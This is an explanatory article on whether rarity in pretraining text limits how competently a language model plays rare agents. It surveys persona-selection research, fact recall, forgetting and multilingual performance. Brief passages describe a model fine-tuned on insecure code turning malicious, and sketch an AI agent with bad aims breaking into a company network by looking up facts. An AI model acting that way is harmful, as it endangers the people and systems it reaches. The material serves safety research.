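# Does pretraining frequency limit how competently a language model can play an agent?

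## What a model does when it plays an agent

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and so do newer AI agents, which write code, browse websites and send email with little supervision. The same model can write as a nurse, a tax lawyer, a pirate or a rogue computer, depending on the prompt. It learned these roles from text that covers them very unevenly. The public web holds millions of polite answers to routine questions but very little by people who have planned a successful coup. Pretraining frequency is how often something occurs in the text a model first learns from. AI safety researchers have a particular reason to ask whether models play rare agents less competently, because there are few real examples of the agents they worry about most, which are exceptionally capable and have bad aims.

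In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer gathers a huge body of text, called the corpus, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next, written p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁). The training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the network gave that token, so a probability of one half gives a penalty of 1 bit, and a probability of 1 in 1,024 gives 10 bits. To generate text, a program draws a token from the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. If its prompt is the first half of a forum argument, it will continue the argument.

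Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training. They train it on dialogues between a user and a character labelled "Assistant" so that the Assistant's turns become more helpful and accurate. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule grades the attempts (for instance, by whether the code passed its tests), and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Pretraining, by contrast, makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text people wrote, whether good or bad.

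### Why predicting text involves modelling its authors

The next word often depends on who is writing. After "I examined the patient and", a surgeon and a faith healer would continue differently, so a network that cannot tell them apart predicts the next word less accurately. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, illustrated the consequences with an imaginary encyclopedia written by three types of author in equal numbers. A-types believe one set of propositions, B-types believe another, and O-types believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network on them without author labels.

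The network still learned the author types. Of the articles it generated, 31% fitted an A-type, 33% a B-type, and the other 36% only an O-type, which is close to the true mix. A linear readout of the network's internal state halfway through an article identified the author's type 98% of the time. The internal state also affected the output. When Andreas started the network from the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. Andreas describes a similar, earlier result with real text. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings and found a single unit that tracked, with 92% accuracy, whether the reviewer liked the product. Forcing that unit up or down made the generated reviews positive or negative.

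The three types in the toy encyclopedia were equally common, so it cannot show the effect of rarity. Andreas gives a more relevant example, a sentence that begins by citing the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, but to continue the sentence well, the network still has to predict what else such a person would believe. Presumably it does this by combining what it learned from more common kinds of authors, such as vegetable enthusiasts and writers on animal minds.

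In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus extended this idea, describing the model as a simulator and the characters in its text as simulacra. The simulator is like the laws of physics, and the simulacra are like the objects that move according to those laws. Predicting a character's lines does not commit the model to the character's goals, just as the laws of physics do not favor one object over another in a collision. janus concluded that a predictive model can simulate agents with any aims and any degree of skill, "bounded above but not below by the model's power". A better predictor therefore does not necessarily play better agents, because predicting a foolish character accurately means producing foolish behavior.

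### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic gave the idea its current name in *The Persona Selection Model* (February 2026). They don't claim the idea is original, and they credit Andreas and janus, among others. They use "persona" to mean any character a model has learned to simulate, whether a real person, a fictional one or an AI system. The Assistant that users talk to is one such persona.

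The forum copy of *The persona selection model* says that pretraining teaches the model a probability distribution over personas, including various hypotheses about what the Assistant is like, such as helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training then works like evidence. When developers train the model to give answer y to input x, hypotheses under which the Assistant would answer y gain weight, and the others lose weight. The result is still a distribution, so the prompt can shift it again in each conversation. To predict how an AI assistant will behave, one asks what this Assistant character would do.

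Some experimental results fit the persona account well. Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by saying that the United States had 38 states. On the persona account, the model was making an ordinary inference about what sort of person uses such names. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that fine-tuning models on third-person stories about human characters could transfer the characters' traits to the Assistant, though the stories gave no direct evidence about the Assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to character traits form early in pretraining and still steer the model after post-training. If this holds generally, the makeup of the pretraining text continues to affect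 the model long after pretraining ends.

There is some doubt about how much the behavioural results prove. The best-known result is that training a model to write insecure code can make it express malice in unrelated conversations. The account explains this easily, since a person who slips vulnerabilities into someone's code is more likely than most to be malicious. But if the model had stayed pleasant, a defender of the account could have replied that most insecure code comes from well-meaning amateurs. It would be harder to explain opposite outcomes this way for the bird names, and harder still for the measurements of internal activity.

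Marks and colleagues are also careful about scope. They do not claim that the Assistant persona explains everything an AI assistant does, and they leave open whether some source of goals lies outside every persona. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary for general readers, adds that longer and more intensive post-training might make future systems less persona-like. Nor does the account rule out new abilities. No persona in the pretraining text knew Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools, so the model learned it afterwards. (How much of post-training consists of drawing out abilities that were already there is in dispute.)

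Marks and colleagues argue that a persona supplies human-like intentions, but their execution is "bounded by the LLM's actual capabilities". They discuss strange mistakes by AI assistants, such as miscounting the letter R in "strawberry", and compare them to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may want the character to be wrong, may be sending readers a coded message, or may believe the claim. An author who believes it can't write a chemist who gets the number right, however hard they try. Marks and colleagues think the first or third explanation applies to most of the bizarre errors AI assistants make.

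This bound applies to the model as a whole, and rarity can limit a persona's competence in two ways. The corpus may contain so little of a skill that the model never learns it, and then no persona can have it. Or the model may have learned the skill from common sources but fail to use it when it plays an uncommon character. The novelist's trouble with boiling water is an example of the first problem only.

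### Selection, fidelity and competence

Suppose someone asks a model to play a chess grandmaster. Selection is how readily the model takes on the role, either by default or when prompted. Fidelity is how closely the portrayal matches the grandmaster's knowledge, traits and manner. Competence is how well the model achieves the grandmaster's aims, which in chess means winning. A model could take on the role readily and talk about pawn structure like a grandmaster, yet lack the competence to avoid leaving its queen where a bishop can take it.

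For a highly skilled persona, competence and likeness are not fully independent, since a complete portrayal of a grandmaster would include good moves. With weaker personas, the two conflict. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) tested models instructed to answer as Norwegian fifth-graders. Real pupils got 68.7% of the questions right, while GPT-5.4 got 97.4% and the four other models all scored above 95%. If the pupil's aim is to answer correctly, the models played the role very competently but bore little resemblance to real pupils.

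*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often simulators chose the same chess moves as 30 ordinary players on the website Lichess. GPT-5.4, prompted to play as each person, matched 23% of their moves. Maia2, a network built to predict human moves at a given skill level, matched 45%, and simulators trained on each player's own records matched 51%. These scores measure only how closely a simulator imitates the player. A brilliant move counts as a miss if the player chose a different one, so the 23% is not evidence that GPT-5.4 played badly.

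A model can also spoil a portrayal by using information the character doesn't have. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, wrote 480 scenes in which a character could not hear or understand something that was said. Across 11 models with downloadable weights, characters used the hidden content about 70 percentage points more often than guessing would produce, even though most of the models could correctly state what the character had perceived. Five of six proprietary models rarely made this error. The error stopped when the prompt contained only what the character had observed.

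*R²A* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) instead separates persona selection from persona realization, which is everything that happens once the model is in a given persona state. It scores the result by success at the task, so realization includes both fidelity and competence. The test character was an "accountable professional" who asks for missing information, admits when a job is impossible and challenges false premises. The same description of this character improved the model's results on some tasks, barely changed them on others and worsened them on several, so taking on a competent-sounding role evidently doesn't guarantee competent work.

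### What it costs to select a rare persona

Selection is the only one of the three that simple arithmetic can describe. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the prompt that a given persona is speaking equal the odds before the prompt multiplied by the strength of the evidence. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition.

log₂(odds after) = log₂(odds before) + bits of evidence

One bit of evidence means that the prompt is twice as probable if the persona is the speaker as it would be otherwise. A persona with a prior probability of one in a million has odds of 1 to 999,999, or about −20 on a base-2 logarithmic scale. Twenty bits of evidence multiply those odds by 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, and make them roughly even (a probability of 51%). Ten more bits raise them to about a thousand to one in the persona's favour. A persona a thousand times rarer, at one in a billion, needs only 30 bits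 to reach even odds, because the evidence needed grows with the logarithm of the rarity.

Twenty bits is not much evidence, since a single name supplies that much if it appears a million times more often in one character's text than elsewhere, and so do twenty independent details that each double the odds. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) found in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that real models behave roughly this way. Their formula adds together the starting log odds, the evidence from examples in the prompt, and a term for direct changes to the network's internal state. For five personas that a small assistant model seldom shows by default, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual answer probabilities on held-out data.

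Their results also show that the simple sum overstates the evidence, because each further example adds less than the one before. If the total grew only with the square root of the number of examples, for instance, and the first was worth one bit, reaching 20 bits would take 400 examples instead of 20. Post-training also increases the evidence needed for other personas, by shifting probability towards the Assistant. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions as simulators of human speakers. Human replies were about as predictable to the base models as their own output. To the post-trained versions, their own output was highly predictable and human replies were much less so, which suggests that they had moved from the range of human speakers towards a single voice. An unusual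 persona will usually require more bits of evidence in an assistant than in its base model. Still, a longer or better prompt can often supply that evidence, so rarity alone is a weak barrier at this step.

Kang and colleagues write the whole process as a mixture, and the formula shows what the arithmetic leaves out. With c for the conversation so far, u for the next utterance and z for the state of the speaker (beliefs, goals, mood),

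p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

The factor p(z | c) describes selection, or how likely each speaker is given the context, and the twenty bits act on this factor. The factor p(u | c, z) describes what that speaker would then say or do, which the model had to learn from training text. Raising the grandmaster's probability from one in a million to near certainty does not improve the moves the model has learned. The twenty bits also cannot help select a persona to which the model assigns zero probability, since multiplying zero odds by any number still gives zero. Whether rarity limits the agents a model can play therefore depends on how it affects fidelity and competence, and no comparable calculation is available for that effect.

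### Counting how often an agent occurs

Researchers measure frequency in several ways. They may count the documents that mention a thing, or count exposures, meaning each occurrence during training, so a document the model trains on three times counts three times. Or they may give a share of all tokens. A small share can still be a lot of text. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, a persona with a one-in-a-million share accounts for ten million tokens, about as much text as a hundred novels. The prior in the calculation above depends on shares, but how much a model can learn about a character may depend more on the absolute amount of text.

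These measures suit a fact or a proper name, which a program can search for, but a type of agent is much harder to count. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and web text seldom records which documents share a speaker. Kang and colleagues note that the data do not encode the speaker's state, which is z in the mixture formula. A search for "grandmaster" finds newspaper profiles with no chess moves in them, but misses thousands of game records that list only the moves. A model learns how grandmasters come across from the profiles and how they play from the game records, so a single total for both would not separate fidelity from competence.

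It is also unclear where one type of agent ends and the next begins. A criminal mastermind shares planning with generals, bookkeeping with accountants and small talk with nearly everyone. The full combination is very rare, but most of its parts are common. A researcher could train a classifier to label agents across a corpus, but the count would depend on how the classifier separated the types. Facts, names and languages have clearer boundaries, which makes them far easier to use in experiments on rarity, but each result needs a further argument before it can be applied to agents.

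## How often a fact must be seen before it is recalled

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) used thousands of short-answer questions to measure how a model's accuracy depends on the amount of relevant text in its corpus. For the question of where Dante was born, for example, a program can count the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The "long tail" in the title refers to the many facts that each appear only a few times.

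### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal and colleagues took their questions from two public collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They ran an entity linker, a program that matches names in a document to entries in a database, over 2.1 terabytes of training text, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. They counted a document as relevant to a question if it mentioned both the question's main entity (Dante) and the answer (Florence). Among questions where the pair appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning either one by itself no longer predicted accuracy.

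The count of relevant documents is rough. When the researchers read one document counted as relevant for each of 300 TriviaQA questions, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful. A count of ten relevant documents therefore includes roughly three that answer the question.

They then tested BLOOM, a family of open models with between 560 million and 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Each prompt contained four solved examples and a new question, but no reference text (a "closed-book" format). The largest BLOOM model answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when its training corpus contained about ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when it contained about ten thousand. Accuracy therefore rose by around ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents. GPT-Neo, a model family trained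 on a different corpus, showed the same pattern.

Questions about rare facts might be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues tested people on them. Human annotators were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. But the annotators could read the relevant Wikipedia text, so this only shows that the questions were not confusing or badly worded.

The retraining experiment is better evidence. The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a web corpus called C4. They then sampled 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to any of them, which removed about 30% of the corpus, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did far worse on questions that used to have many relevant documents, so the documents do cause the correct answers when facts are common. The two models differed little on questions that had only a few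 relevant documents, but the first model already got most of those wrong, so the experiment shows little about rare facts.

### The quadrillion-parameter forecast

Larger models did better on rare facts, and Kandpal and colleagues estimated how large a model would have to be to do well on them. They plotted BLOOM's accuracy on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of its parameter count, and the points fell almost on a straight line (R² = 0.98). Extrapolating that line implies that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters (a quintillion) to match the accuracy of people or of a strong specialised system. Their introduction gives a lower figure, 10¹⁵ (a quadrillion), as an example of the size needed for competitive accuracy on long-tail questions, which is still about 5,700 times the size of the largest BLOOM model.

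The researchers did not expect more text to help much either. At ten points per tenfold increase, five times as much data would add about seven points. More varied sources also looked unlikely to help, because the same facts tend to be common or rare across large corpora. When they ranked the TriviaQA questions by document count in each of five corpora, the correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.87 to 0.97.

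Closed-book scores have since risen much faster than this forecast suggested. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) introduced a test of 1,000 short factual questions that models answer without tools. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on it rose from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026) also tests factual recall, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on it, at 68%. GPT-5.5 led an earlier version with 57%, but the newer version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

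Few developers publish the size of their leading models, but Artificial Analysis (2025) reports that Elon Musk has said xAI's Grok 4 has 3 trillion parameters. At the time, Artificial Analysis ranked Grok 4 first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience. Three trillion parameters is 17 times the size of the largest BLOOM model and about one three-hundredth of a quadrillion.

These scores do not directly test the forecast. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page explains that the question writers selected items that were difficult for GPT-4, and later partly filtered them against three newer models. Nobody selected them by document count, and some will be hard for reasons other than rarity. Still, accuracy of around 70% on questions picked for their difficulty is hard to reconcile with a need for hundreds of times more parameters. Most likely, the line described BLOOM well but later models badly. It was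 fitted to models that differed in size by a factor of about 300, then extended by a further factor of thousands or millions on the assumption that only size would change. Developers also changed the training text, the training methods and what a model does before it answers.

### Facts that are stored but hard to reach

A wrong answer can mean that the model never stored the fact, or that it stored the fact but failed to produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated the two using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. To test storage, they gave the model the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears, then asked it to continue the passage or answer a question about it. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right most of the time on either task. To test recall, they asked four ordinary questions without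 the passage, two in each direction. For example, one direction asks where the band Oasis played its first gig, and the other asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted the fact as recalled if the model was right most of the time on all four.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3, both released in 2025, had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. The researchers used page views as a proxy for frequency. Results for Gemini 3 Pro show that rarity affected recall much more than storage.

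| | Facts from the most viewed fifth of pages | Facts from the least viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled without reasoning, if encoded | 84.6% | 63.3% |

Letting the model write out intermediate thoughts before answering raised recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. A question about where a band first played doesn't require working anything out, so Calderon and colleagues think the extra text helps the model reach what it has already stored, much as thinking about related things can help a person remember a name. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not encoded.

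This changes how to interpret the low accuracy on rare facts in the BLOOM curve. Missing knowledge probably explains much of it in small or older models, but in the largest recent models, more of the trouble is in recalling facts the model has stored. Developers are likely to favor even unpopular Wikipedia pages when they choose training text, and other sites may repeat the contents of those pages. These experiments do not cover much rarer facts, such as one that appears once in an old parish newsletter.

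### How exposures add up and fade

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tested how a language model learns new facts from each exposure. They took partly trained copies of OLMo, an open model whose developers published its training data and intermediate states, and resumed pretraining where it had left off. They added passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, to the ordinary training text. Some passages appeared once, while others appeared ten times, either word for word or paraphrased, at intervals of 100 training steps of about 4 million tokens each. After every step, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the correct endings of sentences about these subjects.

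Each exposure made the right ending more probable within a few steps. Then, as training went on with other text, the gain faded. The loss was fast at first and slower later, and followed a simple rule, in which R is the fraction of the gain that remains and t₁ and t₂ are two times since the last exposure:

change in R ≈ −a · log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

The 7-billion-parameter model halfway through the researchers' range, tested with paraphrased passages and reworded test sentences, lost 23% of the original gain with each tenfold increase in the time since the last exposure (a = 0.23). About 54% of the gain was left after 100 steps and 31% after 1,000. The fitted line reached zero after roughly 87 billion tokens (about 21,000 steps).

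A rough calculation shows why spacing matters so much. Suppose each exposure adds 2 bits, making the right answer four times as probable. Suppose also that each gain fades at the rate above and that the remaining gains add up. Just before the eleventh exposure, the totals would be as follows.

| Steps between exposures | Tokens between exposures | Bits remaining | Right answer is more probable by a factor of |
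|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 billion | 7.8 | 220 |
| 1,000 | 4 billion | 3.2 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 42 billion | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 25,000 | 105 billion | 0 | 1 |

In every row, the network is trained on the fact ten times. In the last row, each gain is lost before the next exposure, so training for longer at the same spacing would not help. Chang and colleagues use the term "learnability threshold" for the longest interval between exposures at which the gains still accumulate. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, an interval of 87 billion tokens corresponds to about 115 evenly spaced occurrences. On this account, a fact's share of the text matters as well as its count, since doubling the corpus without adding mentions of the fact also doubles the gaps between them.

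The exact threshold is very uncertain. The team tracked forgetting for about 1,500 steps after the last exposures, then extrapolated the trend more than tenfold to estimate when it would reach zero. Across the conditions tested on the 7-billion-parameter model, that interval ranged from about 70 billion tokens to over a trillion, which would put the required number of occurrences between about 140 and nine, respectively. Smaller training batches shortened the interval, and the larger of the two models gained more from each exposure. The team also measured probabilities rather than the answers the model would have written.

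The BLOOM curve also shows no sharp cutoff. The model still scores 25% on questions with ten relevant documents, perhaps by educated guessing. For example, TriviaQA accepts "Italy" as an answer to the question about Dante, which a reader who had never heard of Dante Alighieri could guess from his name. Chang and colleagues expect the threshold to vary with how many similar facts the corpus contains. Partial forgetting may also explain the results for Gemini 3 Pro. The small gain left from seeing a fact could be enough to recall it when a whole Wikipedia passage has narrowed the options, but too little when the prompt is a bare question.

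Repeating a fact in the same words raised the probabilities more at first than paraphrasing it, but the gain faded faster, and the two ended at a similar level. Exact repetition also favored the original sentence over reworded versions. A model that must use a fact in conversation therefore probably benefits more from ten different accounts of it than from ten copies of one.

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on synthetic biographies and estimated how many bits of factual knowledge they stored per parameter. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter with 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit with 100 exposures. A day and month of birth carries 8.5 bits (log₂ 365), so even at the lower rate a 7-billion-parameter model could store about 800 million birthdays, not counting the space needed for the names that go with them. The tenfold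 drop in exposures halved capacity, a smaller loss than the table above might suggest. But the biographies made up most of the training data, so these models saw less unrelated text that could cause forgetting than they would in ordinary pretraining.

### A bound from facts seen once

Even a network that never forgot anything would make mistakes about facts missing from its training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on such mistakes for base models, extending a theorem from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The 2025 paper uses "hallucinations" to mean plausible but false statements.

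The theorem concerns arbitrary facts. The standard example is birthdays, which are random and can't be predicted from other people's birthdays, so the network has no pattern to learn. The proof also assumes that the training text has no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that questions appear in the same proportions in testing as in training. Kalai and colleagues point out that realistic departures from several of these assumptions, such as false statements in the corpus, would tend to raise the error rate.

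Suppose the corpus contains N statements of this kind. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once, divided by N. Then with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, which is 364 for a day and month. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. For a calibrated model, the total probability of the statements it rates above a certain threshold matches how often those statements occur in the true distribution. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could lower its penalty just by rescaling its probabilities.

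If two million of ten million birthday statements concern people who appear once, and the other eight million concern 80,000 celebrities who appear a hundred times each, the singleton rate is 20%. The second term subtracts about 0.5 points and the third about 4.2, so a perfectly calibrated base model must give a wrong date at least 15% of the time. With a billion statements in the same proportions, this minimum rises to about 19%. With only 10,000, the third term alone subtracts 90 points, so the theorem gives no useful minimum.

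Kalai and colleagues summarise the result as follows: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, we should expect base models to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. More precisely, the definition divides the number of facts that appear once by the number of statements, not the number of people. In the example, 96% of the people appear only once, but the error rate is lower than that because most questions, like most of the training text, are about celebrities.

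The share of facts seen only once in training sets a minimum error rate, even for a learner that memorises all of them, because it indicates how many questions will concern facts the model has never seen. This follows from an estimate by Alan Turing. If a fifth of the butterflies in a collector's sample belong to species caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is also about a fifth. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a suitable algorithm, which keeps a fact after a single exposure, can get very close to this minimum while staying calibrated. The OLMo experiments suggest that real networks usually don't keep facts after one exposure, so their error rate on facts like these should be well above the minimum.

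### Declining to answer, and looking things up

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never hallucinates, and the theorem allows this because such a model is badly calibrated as a model of text. Post-training can teach a model to decline when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to do so. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing never lowers the score. They suggest telling the model in advance that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With t at 0.9, the penalty is nine points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%.

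Two OpenAI models recalled about the same number of facts, but the one that declined to answer more often gave far fewer false answers. On the original SimpleQA with browsing off, o4-mini was right on 24% of questions and wrong on 75%, according to Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22% and wrong on 26%.

Models differ in how often they decline to answer, which complicates comparisons between them. When Epoch AI, a research group, asked the SimpleQA Verified questions without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. A low score could therefore result from declining to answer as well as from failing to recall the facts. Since August 2026, Epoch has told models that a guess carries no penalty, which cut the average rate of declining from 15% to under 1%.

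Retrieval can supply facts that a model fails to recall. When Kandpal and colleagues put the right 300-word Wikipedia excerpt into GPT-Neo's prompt alongside the question, accuracy rose steeply, especially for rare facts. The models now did best on the questions with the fewest relevant pretraining documents, as people had. In a more realistic version, they used a standard search method that ranks paragraphs by the words they share with the question, and added the top three to the prompt. This improved accuracy at every level of frequency, with the largest gains on rare facts. Accuracy still depended somewhat on frequency, because the search method was slightly worse at finding the right paragraph for rarer facts.

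Later models have become better both at recalling facts and at finding them by search. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes Google's FACTS tests, which include a closed-book set whose answers are all in Wikipedia and a separate set for models with web search. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the first set and 55% fewer on the second. Search fails when nobody has written the fact down or the search tool can't reach it, and a model that has learned to guess may then do so.

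### Arbitrary facts in a role

Suppose a model plays a spy who claims to have grown up in a small town. A suspicious neighbour asks who ran the primary school, which bus goes to the hospital and when the cinema closed. However intelligent the model is, it can't infer these answers from general knowledge. If the town appears in only a few documents, the model may never have learned the answers, or may have learned them too weakly to recall them when casually asked. The portrayal is then less faithful, and also less competent, because a spy's aim is to be believed.

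Declining to answer is good conduct in an assistant, but it could expose the spy, because a real local would know where the hospital bus stops. Inventing an answer is less of a problem for a spy than for most characters. Much of a cover story is made up, and an invented childhood pet does no harm if the spy sticks to it. Invention is dangerous only when the neighbour can check the fact. A briefing document in the prompt, like those human spies prepare from, would cover many of these facts.

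A surgeon depends less on facts of this kind. Much of what a surgeon needs is in every textbook or follows from anatomy and physiology. The rest is arbitrary, such as the maximum dose of a rarely used drug, the settings for one manufacturer's implant, and the patient's allergies. No corpus should contain the patient's allergies, and a human surgeon reads them from the chart. A model with the chart and a drug reference in its prompt has the same information, however rarely those facts appeared in pretraining.

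The same reasoning applies to an agent with bad aims. Whether human or AI, someone breaking into a company's network has to find out which software it runs and who manages the passwords. If an AI agent can search and read, the rarity of such facts in its pretraining data only weakly limits what it can do. But the agent still has to notice that it needs a fact. A surgeon who has never heard that two drugs interact has no reason to look the interaction up, and a model that confidently recalls the wrong dose may not check it.

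Kandpal and colleagues tested only short factual questions, so they left open whether performance on other kinds of task depends on frequency in the same way. A briefing can give a spy a fact, such as when the local cinema closed, but it is less clear that it could teach a skill, such as noticing when a neighbour has stopped believing the cover story.

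## Familiar skills in rare forms: small languages and unusual tasks

A skill can be common in the training text while one of its forms is rare. The web has far more arithmetic problems in English than in Yoruba, a West African language with tens of millions of speakers. The arithmetic is the same in both languages, so the difference between a model's scores roughly shows how much the rarer form lowers performance. Ciphers and programming puzzles allow a similar comparison, sometimes with better control over difficulty.

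### The same exam in English and Yoruba

MMLU is a four-option multiple-choice exam on subjects from elementary mathematics to law. Anthropic's documentation page *Multilingual support* lists Claude models' scores on translations of the exam, each as a percentage of the same model's English score. The table below compares the 2026 models with two from earlier versions of the page.

| Model | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
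|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest model listed in October 2025 | 80.1% | 64.7% | 46.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 96.8% | 89.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (2026) | 96.6% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (2026) | 98.5% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.5% |

Hindi and Swahili are also rare compared with English. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta et al., 2025) notes that each has less than 0.3% as many tokens as English in MADLAD-400, a public corpus of web text in more than 400 languages. Claude Fable 5.2 still gets more than 99% of its English exam score in both languages. Much of the exam tests knowledge, so the model must be able to use a good deal of what it learned from English text when the question is in Swahili.

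The two generations are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic tested the 2025 models on a different set of translations and ran the 2026 models at their highest reasoning setting. The percentages also make weak models look better than they are, because random guessing gets a quarter of the questions right. If the weakest 2025 model scored 80% in English, its Yoruba score was about 37%, only twelve points better than guessing. If Fable 5.2 scored 90% in English, its Yoruba score was little more than one point lower.

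### Reading, reasoning and writing

A model that fails a Swahili maths problem may have misread it, reasoned badly or garbled the reply. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) separates these causes. One of its two main test models was Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba that writes out its working before it answers. The working is mostly in English, whatever the language of the question.

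To keep the model from misreading the problem, the researchers placed a correct English translation at the start of its working. On school-level problems, Qwen3-4B's accuracy in Swahili rose from 29.3% to 88.0%, compared with 96.5% in English. To remove faults in the reply, they took the answer directly from the working, which alone raised the Swahili score only to 31.7%. Both changes together raised it to 90.1%.

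They then divided the gap between the stages by averaging each change's effect with and without the other. For understanding, the formula is

φ_U = ½ [(S_U − S₀) + (S_UT − S_T)]

where S₀ is the original accuracy, S_U the accuracy with the translation, S_T the accuracy with the answer taken from the working, and S_UT the accuracy with both. The Swahili figures give ½ [(88.0 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 31.7)], or about 59 of the 67 points between Swahili and English. The same method assigns about 2 points to the reply, and the researchers attribute whatever remains, about 6 points, to reasoning. Competition problems give nearly the same division. There the translation raised Swahili accuracy from 28.8% to 50.4%, against 53.9% in English.

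So Qwen3-4B could do most of the reasoning, but it often misunderstood the problem. In one example, it had trouble with the Swahili text and ignored a condition about a bad orange. Across ten languages and five models, Kang, Hwang and colleagues found that the better a model translated a language into English, the closer its reasoning scores in that language came to its best (r = 0.95).

The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes work on Indian languages in which models did worse on messages typed in Latin letters than on the same languages in native script, even when the models seemed to understand what the user wanted. The survey also points to the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Tokenizers built mainly for English break the words of rarer languages into many small pieces, which makes patterns in those languages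 harder to learn.

The exam and the maths problems are scored only on a letter or a number, so a model could match its English score in Yoruba and still write stilted Yoruba. There is less evidence on writing quality, but Badhe and colleagues report that models often slip into the dominant language when they should be mixing two languages the way bilingual speakers do. Anthropic suggests asking Claude for "idiomatic speech as if it were a native speaker" to make its writing more fluent. If that works, some of the missing fluency is due to the voice the model adopts by default.

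Language can also change the character a model portrays. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026) summarises research that Anthropic published in July 2026 on the values Claude expresses in different languages. Claude was warm and reassuring in Hindi, more inclined to challenge the user's assumptions in English and Russian, and deferential in Arabic. Claude's exam scores in Hindi, Arabic and English are almost level, so language here affects how faithfully the model portrays the Assistant persona but hardly changes its competence.

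### How text in one language helps with another

Researchers use "transfer" for the help that training on one thing gives with another. Longpre and colleagues measured it between languages in 774 training runs, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They predict how well a model will learn a language from its effective amount of data:

effective data = own text + Σ τᵢ × text in helper language i + τ_other × all other text

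Each τ is a weight estimated from the training runs. To use invented figures, if a language has 1 billion tokens of its own and a close relative has 100 billion with a weight of 0.05, the relative adds the equivalent of 5 billion tokens, five times the language's own total. The full formula also discounts repeated text, because a model learns less from each further pass over the same documents.

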